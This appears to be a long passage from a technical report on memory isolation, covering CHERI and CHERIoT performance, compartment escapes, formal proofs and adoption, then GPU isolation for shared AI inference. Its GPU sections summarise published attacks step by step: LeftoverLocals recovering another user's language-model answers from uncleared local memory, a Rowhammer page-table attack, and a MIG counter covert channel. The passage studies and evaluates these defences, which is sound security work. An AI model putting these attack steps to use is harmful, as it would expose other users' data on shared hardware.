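In the same 2015 paper, Watson and colleagues timed a call that passed no data, on a prototype running at 100 MHz:

| Type of call | Cycles, including the return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 12 |
| CHERI compartment | 632 |
| Separate process with shared memory | About 33,000 |
| Separate process, data sent through a pipe | About 41,000 |

The gap between CHERI and processes narrowed as the calls passed more data. Above about 4 KiB, copying the data took longer than crossing the CHERI boundary. For very large buffers, the process with shared memory was nearly as fast as CHERI, while the pipe remained about five times slower because it copied the data more often.

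In 2016, the follow-up by Watson and colleagues put the overhead at about 500 cycles for CHERI and more than 17,000 for processes. New instructions that clear many registers at once had saved 172 cycles, and checking object types in hardware had saved another 44. An instruction that jumped straight into the compartment would have saved another 145, but removed the trusted stack that guarantees a return to the caller.

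These results are good evidence that CHERI outperforms process boundaries as most developers use them, but not that it outperforms the fastest possible process boundary. Both comparisons used FreeBSD's standard ways of communicating between processes, and a kernel built for fast messages, such as L4, would probably have narrowed the gap. The prototype was also a simple design on a reprogrammable chip, so its cycle counts are a poor guide to a modern processor's.

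CHERI's advantage in sharing memory is harder to match. When gzip ran its compression library in a separate process, the extra time grew with the size of the file, because all the data had to pass between the two processes. The overhead was small and nearly constant when the library ran in a CHERI compartment.

### Early results on Morello

Morello runs at 2.5 GHz. Arm had 12 months to build it, so the company adapted an existing processor, the Neoverse N1, and left many parts unchanged. Watson and colleagues therefore warn against using Morello's speed to predict how fast a commercial CHERI processor would be.

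Researchers ran Morello's design on reprogrammable chips, where they could modify it, to separate CHERI's own overhead from the prototype's flaws. They ran seven SPECint 2006 benchmark programs and compared each with a version that used ordinary pointers on the same hardware.

| Configuration | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as shipped, full protection | 28.0% |
| Simpler jumps, to avoid a branch-prediction problem | 15.0% |
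| The same, with a fix for slow capability writes | 7.4% |
| The same, with a longer queue for writes | 5.7% |
| Estimate for an optimized design | 1.8–3.0% |

Morello's largest flaw was in branch prediction. The processor predicts a jump's destination but not the bounds that will apply there, so it often has to wait after a call or return. The second flaw arose because writing a capability can cause a fault that depends on the value written, and the N1 core on which Morello is based was not designed to handle such faults. Newer Arm cores already handle a similar problem for memory tagging. The write queue was also too short, because a pair of capabilities takes up two places in it, instead of the one used by a pair of ordinary pointers.

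Every row after the first gives up part of the protection for jumps, and the last row uses no capabilities for the program's pointers. Its figure comes from programs whose ordinary pointers were padded to 128 bits, on the assumption that larger pointers are the only unavoidable overhead, but the programs still loaded and stored only 64 bits of each pointer. The lowest slowdown measured with actual capabilities in this study was 5.7%. The study's authors include CHERI's designers, and they had to leave out some programs that nobody had adapted, such as old versions of GCC and Perl.

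### Twenty workloads on CheriBSD

In *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, Sun, Singer and Wang (2025) ran 20 workloads on Morello hardware under CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI. The table shows a selection. Its last column gives the share of memory reads that went through capabilities or fetched them, according to the processor's counters.

| Program | Change in running time | With simpler jumps | Capability reads |
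|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation (lbm) | −8% | −8% | 0.1% |
| Language model generating text (LLaMA.cpp) | +1% | +1% | 0.2% |
| File compression (xz) | +6% | +6% | 12% |
| Go-playing program (leela) | +23% | +14% | 24% |
| SQLite database | +61% | +55% | 50% |
| Network simulation (omnetpp) | +87% | +74% | 61% |
| XML conversion (xalancbmk) | +104% | +45% | 81% |
| JavaScript engine (QuickJS) | +166% | – | 57% |

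Capabilities slow down pointer-heavy programs a lot but barely affect programs that mostly read long arrays of numbers. A 64-byte cache line holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so the same data structures take up more of the cache and the processor fetches data from lower cache levels or main memory more often. Larger structures also spread over more pages, which tends to cause more TLB misses.

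QuickJS was the worst case because it ran more than 18,000 small JavaScript programs in a row, each creating and discarding many objects. Its memory footprint grew by 36%, and its second-level cache miss rate rose from 2.5% to 5.4%.

The branch-prediction flaw accounts for more than half of the slowdown in XML conversion but little of it in SQLite, so the 1.8–3.0% estimate seems too low for pointer-heavy programs. But Sun and colleagues tested only the shipped chip, so it is unclear how much the other two fixes would help. The workload and the operating system probably also affect the slowdown, since Meignan--Masson and colleagues found no measurable slowdown for SQLite on Morello under Linux.

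More recent hardware offers some evidence that the overhead can fall. CHERI Alliance's *CVA6-CHERI Overview* (2026) describes a version of CVA6, an open-source processor core for the RISC-V instruction set. The core completes 1.09 instructions per cycle without CHERI and 1.02 with it. A program with the same number of instructions would take about 7% longer with CHERI, though CHERI programs may also need more instructions. The designers see ways to close the gap. For example, capability operations currently share a unit with branches, so the core can't start both in the same cycle. They also want to try 128-byte cache lines, which would hold eight capabilities.

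### What it took to divide real software

Watson and colleagues estimate that by 2023, more than 70 companies, universities and government bodies had adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code to CHERI's memory protection. Dividing a program into compartments takes further work.

Kressel and colleagues tried two methods on Morello with a small research operating system. In the first, they put five functions of the encryption library libsodium into sandboxes and turned the pointers passed to them into capabilities. An experienced programmer needed one or two hours per function and changed between 5 and 73 lines. A large component would take much longer because many more pointers would need changing.

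Their second method gave two compartments a common region for all shared data, so they only had to mark which variables belonged there. They used it to separate SQLite from the 5,800 lines of code that manage its files, which took about two days and fewer than 300 changed lines. It protects less, since each compartment can always reach everything in the shared region. It also doesn't extend to three compartments that all need the same data, because each compartment's memory has to be one continuous range.

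The slowdown depended mostly on how often the program crossed the boundary:

| What they isolated | Crossings per 1,000 instructions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Two text-conversion functions in libsodium | Fewer than 0.67 | 0.1% |
| One encryption function in libsodium | 0.67 | 12.2% |
| File management in SQLite | 2.49 | 119.9% |

Isolating all five libsodium functions slowed the library less than isolating the encryption function alone. The encryption function constantly calls a tiny helper, and when the helper was outside the sandbox, every call crossed the sandbox boundary. Moving one small function into the sandbox can therefore matter more than making each crossing faster.

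A crossing took under 400 cycles when the necessary data was in the cache and 900 to 1,000 when it wasn't, which was rare. At 400 cycles, 100,000 crossings a second use 1.6% of a Morello core. Intel's protection keys slowed SQLite slightly less in a similar test, because CHERI's switching code had more steps. The divided SQLite was 1.4 times as fast as ordinary SQLite on Linux, but the research system avoids the usual switch into the kernel for each file operation, so the speedup is little evidence of CHERI's own speed.

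Networking code is a more favourable case. In *Enabling Security on the Edge*, Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues (2025) put a program and the library that handles its internet connections in separate compartments, changing 152 lines of the library, about 1% of it. Sending data to the library took about 200 nanoseconds longer than without compartments. At 80,000 sends a second, that delay uses 1.6% of a core.

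They also measured an extra 125 nanoseconds when the program and the library shared one compartment. That delay seems to come mainly from the measurement, because reading the clock meant leaving the compartment.

The divided system kept the full speed of its network connection, 941 megabits a second. The network card was the bottleneck and the processor had spare capacity, so this is weaker evidence of low overhead than it may seem. When two programs shared one networking compartment, each send took around 19,000 nanoseconds longer because the programs had to wait for the same lock. The lock isn't part of CHERI, but a design that puts a shared service in its own compartment will often need one.

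### Why freed memory needs an extra mechanism

A capability records which memory it covers but not how long the program may use it. After a program frees a buffer, old capabilities for it remain valid, and *PoisonCap* (2026) points out that copies of them may be anywhere in memory.

CheriBSD deals with this through a system called Cornucopia Reloaded, which Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cornucopia Reloaded*, describe:

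1. When the program frees memory, the allocator puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it, and marks it in a table with one bit for every 16 bytes.
2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, typically 25% of the heap according to *CHERI-D* (2026), the kernel starts a sweep.
3. The sweep examines the capabilities in the program's registers and memory, and turns off the tag of each one that belongs to quarantined memory. It skips pages that have never held a capability.
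4. After the sweep, no usable pointer to the old memory remains, so the allocator can reuse it.

CHERI's validity tags let a sweep of memory distinguish pointers from numbers that look like them, which can't be done reliably on an ordinary processor.

An earlier version, Cornucopia, had to pause the whole program to finish each sweep. Reloaded uses a feature Arm added to Morello that stops the program when it loads a capability from a page the sweep hasn't reached. The kernel checks that page, then lets the program continue. Filardo and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the pauses without using more processor time than Cornucopia. The extra memory traffic from revocation also fell, to a median of 87% of Cornucopia's level on standard benchmarks and under half on a database test.

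The quarantine holds memory that the program could otherwise use, and the background sweep occupies another core, fills the caches and uses memory bandwidth. Sweeping after every free would take too long, so a program can still use freed memory until the next sweep. Filardo and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because an attacker usually can't exploit an old pointer until the memory has been reallocated.

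*PICASSO* (2026) describes sweeping as "the most contested aspect of CHERI" and proposes giving each allocation's capabilities a number that the processor looks up on every access. Freeing the memory then only requires cancelling the number. *FRESCO* (2026) explains that this removes the quarantine and makes sweeps rarer, but it adds a check to every access, and the processor needs caching to make that check fast.

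### How code can escape a compartment

Guzairov and colleagues tested CHERI compartments against a malicious library, such as one an attacker has inserted into a program's supply chain. The library couldn't forge capabilities, so it searched for ones that trusted code had left accessible. Each capability it found could lead to more, and a short recursive program followed them all.

| Attack | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its protections on |
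|---|---|---|
| Search the stack for capabilities left by earlier calls | Works | Blocked, because each library has its own stack |
| Ask the system to load a library, then follow pointers in the record it returns | Works | Works |
| Allocate memory repeatedly and search it for capabilities left by its last owner | Works | Works |
| Keep pointers to freed memory and wait for the program to reuse it | Works | Blocked by revocation |

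On CheriBSD, they used the second attack to read a private encryption key belonging to the main program. The search was easier because they had already found the key's general location with a debugger, and because the key was stored as text with a recognizable heading.

Guzairov and colleagues attribute the flaws to the operating systems rather than to the CHERI architecture. The fixes are fairly simple and include sealing the record the system returns and clearing memory before reuse. CheriBSD's library compartments are still experimental, and Morello Linux has almost no built-in support for them.

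But the attacks reveal a weakness of capability-based isolation. A leaked capability carries its access rights with it, whereas a pointer leaked to another process is only a number there. The trusted computing base therefore includes the memory allocator, the code that loads libraries and any other code that handles powerful capabilities, and one mishandled pointer in any of them can break the isolation. The study also excluded attacks through direct system calls, which had defeated protection keys on Linux, so a complete sandbox has to restrict system calls too.

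Capabilities don't stop side channels either. In 2015, before Spectre, Watson and colleagues acknowledged that CHERI relies on the underlying hardware for strong isolation, and pointed to known leaks through shared caches. Compartments in one process share caches and branch predictors, much as websites did in Chrome before site isolation. A processor could also enforce a capability's bounds during speculative execution, which would block some attacks that get past software checks. But speculative execution could still leak data that a trusted compartment is allowed to read, so a separate process remains safer for code such as JavaScript from unknown websites.

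## CHERIoT and the route of CHERI into products

Arm made only a limited number of Morello boards, all for research. The first commercial CHERI chips will probably be microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside sensors, locks and industrial equipment. CHERIoT, which began as a Microsoft research project, is a processor architecture and an operating system designed together for these devices. Each software component starts with access only to its own code and private memory, and a call to another component typically takes a few hundred cycles. CHERIoT has had a stable specification since November 2025, but a year later it was still unclear whether anyone could buy the chips in volume.

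### One call between compartments

When a CHERIoT device starts, a program called the loader gives each compartment a capability for its code, another for its data, and an import table. This table lists the functions in other compartments that the compartment may call and the hardware it may use. At first, the compartment's only capabilities that point outside its own memory are in this table.

The entries for other compartments' functions are sealed, and only the switcher, a short piece of trusted code, can unseal them. Suppose a device's main program wants the network compartment to send a message. Amar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHERIoT RTOS*, describe how such a call works:

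1. The program passes the switcher its arguments and the sealed capability for the network compartment's send function.
2. The switcher saves the program's state and records where to return on a separate stack that no compartment can reach.
3. Both compartments use the same working stack. The switcher narrows the stack capability to the part the program isn't using, and clears that part.
4. It unseals the entry, loads the capabilities for the network compartment's code and data, clears all registers that don't hold arguments, and jumps to the function.
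5. When the function finishes, the switcher clears the stack and registers again, restores the program's capabilities and returns.

The program can also lend a buffer for a single call by marking the buffer's capability as local. The receiver can then store the capability only on the stack, which the switcher clears on return. In a stricter version, every pointer the receiver loads through that capability also becomes local, so a program can safely lend a whole linked list.

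The switcher has about 355 instructions and takes up 1.4 KB. Amar and colleagues timed it on a reprogrammable chip running at 33 MHz, a typical speed for these devices. The values in the last column come from the formula for boundary crossings.

| Type of call | Cycles | Core time lost at 1,000 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function | 6 | 0.02% |
| Shared library | 14 | 0.04% |
| Compartment, empty call | 209 | 0.6% |
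| Compartment, 256 bytes of stack used | 452 | 1.4% |
| Compartment, 1 KiB of stack cleared for each side | 1,284 | 3.9% |

Clearing the stack accounts for most of the difference between the last three rows. Giving each compartment its own stack would make calls faster but use more memory, which is scarcer on these devices. An extra compartment otherwise needs only 83 bytes.

Some code gains little from a compartment. CHERIoT Platform's *Why does CHERIoT have compartments and libraries?* (2026) gives the example of the standard function for copying memory. If that function were malicious, the program would hardly work, so isolating it would add overhead for little benefit. CHERIoT puts such code in shared libraries, which keep no mutable data of their own and don't need the switcher.

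To test a complete system, Amar and colleagues built a device that runs JavaScript and receives notifications over an encrypted connection. The system had 13 compartments, fit in 243 KB of memory and used 46.5% of the processor on average. When they deliberately crashed the networking code, the system restarted that compartment in 0.27 seconds, but reconnecting to the server took another 12 seconds. The test shows that the design fits on a cheap device, but not how much the compartment boundaries slow it down, because they had no comparable system without compartments.

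### Chip area, power and speed

Small RISC-V chips usually protect memory with physical memory protection (PMP), which checks each access against a short list of memory regions. Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (2023), in *CHERIoT*, compared it with capabilities on Ibex, a small open-source core:

| Version of the core | Logic gates | Estimated power at 300 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| No memory protection | 26,988 | 1.44 mW |
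| PMP with 16 entries | 55,905 | 2.16 mW |
| Capabilities | 58,110 | 2.58 mW |
| Capabilities and a check for freed memory | 58,431 | 2.58 mW |
| The same, with background sweeping | 61,422 | 2.73 mW |

The full CHERIoT core needs about 10% more gates than the core with PMP and uses an estimated 26% more power. The power figures are preliminary, and according to the 2023 paper, the power model may overestimate the increase because it relies too much on the number of gates.

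lowRISC, the organization that maintains Ibex, later found that CHERIoT enlarged the core by 57% and PMP by 42%. These increases are smaller than those of 2023, probably because lowRISC started from a fuller version of the core, but CHERIoT again comes out about 10% larger than PMP. On a complete security chip, where the core takes up little of the area, CHERIoT added 1% and PMP 0.6%.

CHERIoT has a larger effect on speed, lowering Ibex's score on a standard benchmark by about 21%. Ibex has a narrow connection to memory, so loading one capability takes two reads, and the check for freed memory adds a further delay. On Flute, a larger core with a wider connection, the loss was only about 6%. Much of the slowdown on Ibex therefore comes from keeping the core small.

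CHERIoT protects against the use of freed memory more strongly than Morello does. The processor keeps one bit for every eight bytes of heap memory, and the allocator sets a buffer's bits when a program frees it. Whenever a program loads a capability, the processor checks the corresponding bit and invalidates the capability if it points to freed memory. Old pointers stop working as soon as the program frees the buffer, whereas on CheriBSD they work until the next sweep. CHERIoT still sweeps memory before reusing it, but a sweep of 1 MiB takes about 1.5 milliseconds at 250 MHz.

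### Why compartments can be the default here

A full sweep is practical because microcontrollers have little memory. Chips that sell for under a dollar typically have 32 KB of RAM, and chips for networked devices often have up to 512 KB.

These chips also have no MMU, so CHERIoT doesn't have to compete with an isolation mechanism that already works. Many of them control machinery and must respond within a fixed time, which would be hard to guarantee with page-table walks of varying length. The existing alternatives are weak. Amar and colleagues write that cheap devices often support only eight protected domains, and some manufacturers add a second microcontroller to separate critical software. CHERIoT could reduce the price of a device if it lets the manufacturer leave out that extra chip.

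The biggest advantage of embedded devices may be that one manufacturer builds all the software for a device and recompiles it for each chip. A phone or server has to run programs that other companies compiled years ago. *CHERIoT*, a set of Microsoft slides by Norton-Wright, Amar and colleagues, explains that full control of the software let the designers break compatibility and drop support for ordinary pointers.

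Because CHERIoT's compartments are set at build time, they are also easier to inspect. The build tools list every function and hardware device that each compartment can reach. A manufacturer can use this list to automatically reject firmware in which, for example, more than one compartment can open network connections.

Developers still have to protect the interfaces between compartments. The 25,000-line FreeRTOS networking code ran on CHERIoT without source changes, but Amar and colleagues wrote 1,700 lines around it so that callers who distrust each other could share it safely. A 60,000-line security library already designed for untrusted callers needed fewer than ten changed lines and one annotation.

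### What the Griotte proof covers

Testing can only rule out attacks that someone has thought to try. In September 2026, Rousseau, Georges and colleagues proved in *Griotte* that a simplified version of the switcher protects a compartment whatever code other compartments run. They checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

One of their examples has a trusted compartment, K, with two private variables, *b* and *c*, and two compartments, B and C, that may be hostile:

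1. K sets both variables to 0, gives B a permanent pointer to *b*, and calls B. When B returns, *c* must still be 0.
2. K sets *b* to 42, gives C a pointer to *c*, and calls C. When C returns, *b* must still be 42.

B still has its pointer to *b* during the second step and could have passed it to C if the two could communicate. The proof therefore relies on the import tables, which show that neither can call the other. Manufacturers can check this condition in the firmware before shipping it.

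Rousseau and colleagues also proved that a compartment lent a pointer for a single call can't keep it after the call ends. On Morello Linux, Guzairov and colleagues had used a malicious library to find useful capabilities that earlier calls left on the stack. The proof rules out such leftovers in the simplified system.

The proof has several important limits:

- It assumes that the loader has set up every compartment correctly.
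- The model has no interrupts, no other exceptions and no concurrent threads.
- It leaves out the memory allocator and the scheduler, which the real system has to trust for some of its guarantees.
- It covers whether hostile code can change private data, but not whether it can read it.

The verified switcher has about 150 lines of assembly code, less than half the length of the real one, which also handles interrupts and switches between threads. The verified version lacks an optimization that limits how much of the stack the real switcher clears. The proof is therefore strong evidence for the design of a compartment call but weaker evidence for the code in a product.

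Other groups are working on the missing parts. *VeriCHERI* (2024) applies formal verification to the hardware design of the CHERIoT Ibex core, which Griotte assumes is correct. *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) outlines a plan to prove the operating system, the loader and a processor correct.

### What was on sale in late 2026

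Most new CHERI work uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can implement. With a shared CHERI standard, compilers and operating systems would not need a separate version for each manufacturer's chips. In May 2026, RISC-V International's draft of that standard (2024) was marked "stable", a stage that still allows limited changes. The draft includes extensions for CHERIoT, but its hypervisor support was still experimental. In August, the main manuals in RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* still dated from January, before the CHERI draft was finished.

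The CHERI-RISC-V standard has advanced slowly. *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation* (Kurd, 2025) presented version 0.9.5 in April 2025. Thirteen months later, LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added the first support for the standard to the main version of the compiler, based on draft 0.9.8.2.

| Product or project | Status |
|---|---|
| Morello | Research boards, limited number made |
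| lowRISC's Sonata | Development board based on CHERIoT Ibex |
| CHERIoT Ibex and Kudu | Open-source processor designs |
| Codasip's X730 | Processor design for other companies to build into chips |
| SCI Semiconductor's ICENI | First chips made in 2025, volume production unconfirmed |
| CHERI Linux | Working kernel, developed outside the main Linux project |

SCI Semiconductor, which employs several of CHERIoT's designers, has repeatedly missed its target dates. A poster from CHERIoT Platform (2023) set 2024 as the target for its first chips. In November 2025, CHERIoT Platform (2025) reported that the first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026. But in November 2026, Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, described the company as "developing" ICENI.

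The ICENI chips use version 1.0 of CHERIoT, which *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* (Finney, 2025) describes as a stable platform. The project plans to align CHERIoT with the RISC-V standard, so early buyers may later have to support two versions.

Codasip's X730 is meant for larger systems. In a talk covered by Edge (2025) in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, Codasip's Carl Shaw said that CHERI's overhead on this core was under 5% in both chip area and speed. These company figures are plausible for a core designed for CHERI from the start, but Morello's results suggest that programs with many pointers could slow down much more.

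By August 2025, Shaw's team had Linux 6.16 running with capabilities for every pointer in the kernel. Networking and USB worked, but the team had only just started on compartments. Kernel drivers are especially hard to isolate because they need access to much of the kernel.

### Fifteen teams try CHERI

*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) studied what happens when developers outside the CHERI project adopt it. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave Morello boards and up to 12 months of funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. Each team chose its own software to adapt, and the choices included drone components, a smart camera, a vehicle monitor and a Python interpreter. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI.

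Faily coded the teams' final reports by theme and found no new themes after the twelfth. Six kinds of problem held the teams back:

- **Dependencies.** One team couldn't install a Python package because two libraries it needed didn't exist for CheriBSD.
- **Scarce knowledge.** Instructions were outdated or scattered, and teams found too little guidance on compartments.
- **Missing tools.** Some development tools were unavailable or worked only partly.
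- **Performance.** Some of the adapted software ran more slowly.
- **Instability.** The board or its operating system could be unreliable.
- **Technical debt.** Old software needed work before it would run on the new system.

Tool support, improvements in code quality, and how little some code needed to change all helped. Faily also identified five ways a badly configured CHERI system could add vulnerabilities, including unsafe default settings and memory leaks.

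The study doesn't measure how common or serious each problem was, and one person coded all the data. Some of the trouble came from using a research prototype. Dependencies are a more lasting problem, because better hardware alone won't fix them. Shaw reports that developers adapted the KDE desktop by changing only 0.02% of its code, but someone still has to make and maintain even a small change. One team in the study worked on an open-source project whose developers were busy with their own overhaul and had little interest in CHERI.

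### Chips wait for software, and software for chips

Faily describes a deadlock in which software companies want evidence that adapting their products will pay off, and chip makers want evidence that customers will buy. Neither can easily get that evidence until the other invests.

Governments have paid for much of the early work. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the start of CHERI in 2010. In 2019, Britain began the five-year Digital Security by Design programme, which paid for Morello and Sonata and helped developers try them before there was a market for CHERI hardware. But research funding doesn't guarantee a chip maker any sales, and a large government order for CHERI devices would address that problem more directly.

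Regulation has had a less direct effect. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in connected products for years after sale. That makes preventing vulnerabilities more valuable, but the law doesn't require CHERI or any other particular mechanism. Safety rules can slow adoption. Amar and colleagues note that some suppliers provide only a compiled program because a regulator approved that exact version. Such a program would have to be recompiled for CHERIoT and would probably need a new approval.

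CHERIoT makes the deadlock easier to break because a manufacturer needs only enough software for one device, whereas server customers expect thousands of existing programs to work from the first day.

### Would rewriting the software be better?

Memory-safe languages such as Rust need no new hardware and can prevent many bugs before a product ships. CHERI stops a bad access only when the program runs, and the program then normally crashes unless the developer has written code to recover. DARPA also funds TRACTOR, a programme to translate C code into Rust automatically. If it succeeds, Rust could replace much of the old code that CHERI was meant to protect.

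CHERI's supporters reply that a lot of code will be hard to replace. Faily points out that military software often stays in use for decades and may need certification. Norton-Wright and colleagues add that rewriting is expensive, can introduce new bugs and needs programmers who are in short supply. Allocators, schedulers and code that controls hardware also have to do things that safe languages normally forbid.

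In 2025, Shaw doubted that AI could translate C reliably enough for every kind of program. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so the cost of rewriting is now a weaker objection, but someone still has to test and certify the result.

Compartments are a stronger argument for CHERI, because they also limit what a malicious library can do. Amar and colleagues use the example of liblzma, a compression library in which an attacker hid a backdoor in 2024. The malicious code ran while the library was loading and replaced a function that the remote-login program OpenSSH used to check encryption keys. On CHERIoT, liblzma would normally have its own compartment and couldn't reach that function. If a new version tried to use the network, the build report would show the extra permission.

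Rust would have blocked that loading trick, but Amar and colleagues argue that a malicious Rust library could still compromise the program in other ways. For example, it could overwrite the program's memory through the same Linux file that helped defeat protection keys, or exploit a flaw in the Rust compiler.

They reasoned through this case but didn't test it, and several of them work for SCI. They also assume that developers isolate the library and check what it returns. But they identify a real gap in the case for rewriting. A language-based system like Singularity can isolate programs, but CHERIoT can also isolate existing C and C++ code.

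For new software on existing chips, a safe language is the more practical choice, since it needs no special hardware. CHERI is more useful where developers must keep old code or a device combines software from suppliers who don't trust each other. The two can also be used together, and Shaw expects a Rust compiler for CHERI.

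## Isolation between models that share an accelerator

Most AI models run on GPUs, processors that do thousands of calculations at once. A single customer often can't keep a data-centre GPU busy, so cloud companies let several share one. GPUs now have isolation boundaries like those of ordinary processors, including page tables, fixed partitions and encrypted virtual machines. With suitable software, encryption slows a large language model by only a few percent. Keeping users' cached text apart can add more overhead, because language models need less computation when users share work.

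### What the GPU's MMU protects

Programs can take turns on an NVIDIA GPU or run on it at the same time through Multi-Process Service. Either way, the GPU's own MMU keeps them apart. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each process has its own page tables, which the driver sets up and stores in GPU memory. As on an ordinary processor, a program can't address another program's pages.

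The MMU doesn't cover everything, however. Each group of GPU cores also has a small, fast scratch area called local memory, which programs reach without page tables. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. They used this to read another user's conversation with a language model:

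1. The attacker repeatedly runs a short GPU program that copies out whatever is in local memory. It can be under ten lines long and needs no special rights.
2. The attacker compares the data with open models to find out which one the victim is using.
3. The attacker then looks for the input to the model's last layer, which is small enough to fit in local memory.
4. The last layer's weights are public, so the attacker can repeat its calculation and recover the model's answer.

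On a large AMD card, each run leaked about 5.5 MB, or 181 MB over one query to a 7-billion-parameter model. Clearing local memory after each program prevents the leak. By February 2024, Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some devices, while AMD was still working on a plan. NVIDIA's GPUs weren't affected, possibly because researchers had found similar leaks in them years earlier.

Sorensen and Khlaaf trace the weakness to the GPU's origins in graphics, where speed was critical and leaks rarely mattered. GPU designs also changed quickly, and their specifications were often vague.

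Lin and colleagues attacked the page tables with Rowhammer, a technique in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. They got the driver to place one of the attacker's page tables next to such a row. A flipped bit then made an entry in that table point to another of the attacker's page tables, which the attacker could edit to reach all of the GPU's memory. They stole encryption keys and model weights, and cut some models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in a library.

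The attack could also take over the whole machine, even though an IOMMU restricted which main memory the GPU could reach. The driver trusted data in memory that the GPU was allowed to write, much as a browser might use values from a sandboxed decoder without checking them.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated this on one workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, with error correction turned off. Turning it on would make the attack much harder, but can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes 6% of its memory. They found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default.

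### Fixed partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a data-centre GPU into up to seven partitions. Each has its own cores and its own share of the cache, memory and memory bandwidth, so heavy load on one partition shouldn't slow the others.

The drawback of partitioning a GPU is that one partition can't use another's idle capacity. If seven customers have equal partitions and only one is active, about six sevenths of the processing power sits unused. If they took turns on the whole GPU, the active customer could use all of it. Memory is also a problem for language models. A 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights needs about 14 GB, but the smallest partition of an 80 GB H100 has about 10 GB. Larger partitions could hold the model, but each would need its own copy of the weights.

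MIG also leaves some hardware shared. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts its accesses to pages in the processor's memory and has the driver move busy pages into its own. All partitions share one pool of counters, so two programs in different partitions can use it to send each other bits:

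1. The receiver reads a page 254 times, two short of the number that makes the page move.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads several hundred other pages, which pushes the receiver's counter out of the pool. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its page twice more. If the page moves, the bit was 0.

This method carried about 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.03 seconds. It needs a cooperating program in the victim's partition. A second method doesn't, because the partitions also share a driver, and the victim's activity delays the driver's response to the attacker. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this delay to identify, with around 90% accuracy, which language model the victim was running, and to estimate to within about five how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it had processed.

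NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse. That argument is reasonable for the second method, which reveals the length of a prompt but not its text. It is less convincing for the first, since MIG is meant to separate customers who don't trust each other.

Giving each customer a whole GPU doesn't remove every leak either. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrates attacks through the links between GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between GPUs that use the same main memory.

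### Confidential computing on GPUs

Unlike partitions, a confidential virtual machine protects customers from the cloud company, whose staff and hypervisor control the physical machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU, starting with the H100.

A GPU normally reads main memory directly, but it can't read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the data again with a key that it shares with the GPU, and puts it in an ordinary buffer. The GPU then copies and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

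The customer also needs proof that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode, which is the purpose of attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the steps:

1. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacturing.
2. The GPU uses it to sign a report on its state, and the processor supplies a similar report on the virtual machine.
3. A verification service compares both with known good values.
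4. If they match, the customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

This usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

Accounts differ on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's memory as unprotected and reports that the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe Blackwell's memory as closed to outside access but unencrypted. They found that matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300, a Blackwell GPU. But transfers over one connection from the processor slowed from 55 GB to 11 GB a second.

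### How much speed confidential inference loses

Confidential mode therefore slows a model mainly when data or commands cross between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 µs longer. The cost of these commands follows the same kind of formula as other boundary crossings:

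added time per step = pieces of work per step × 12 µs

A step produces one new token for every request in the batch. In a test of a 9-billion-parameter model served with vLLM, each step took 2.28 ms longer, which corresponds to roughly 190 pieces of work. At a batch size of eight, that made a step 50% longer. Software can record a whole step in advance and send it as one piece. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

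The table shows how much throughput fell at different numbers of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA measured the last row, and Asad and Grunseid the others.

| GPUs and software | Model parameters | 16 requests | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | 8 billion | 34% | 35% | 39% | – |
| One B200, model that can't overlap steps | 120 billion | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% | – |
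| Eight B200s, patched software | 229 billion | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| B300 system, patched software | 397 billion | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7.5% |

The first row is so much worse because, in confidential mode, copying each new token back to the processor blocks the scheduler, so the GPU waits. Serving software normally makes this copy while the GPU starts the next step. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed the wait, and a patched server then ran a 72-billion-parameter model with a loss of under 1% at up to 32 requests.

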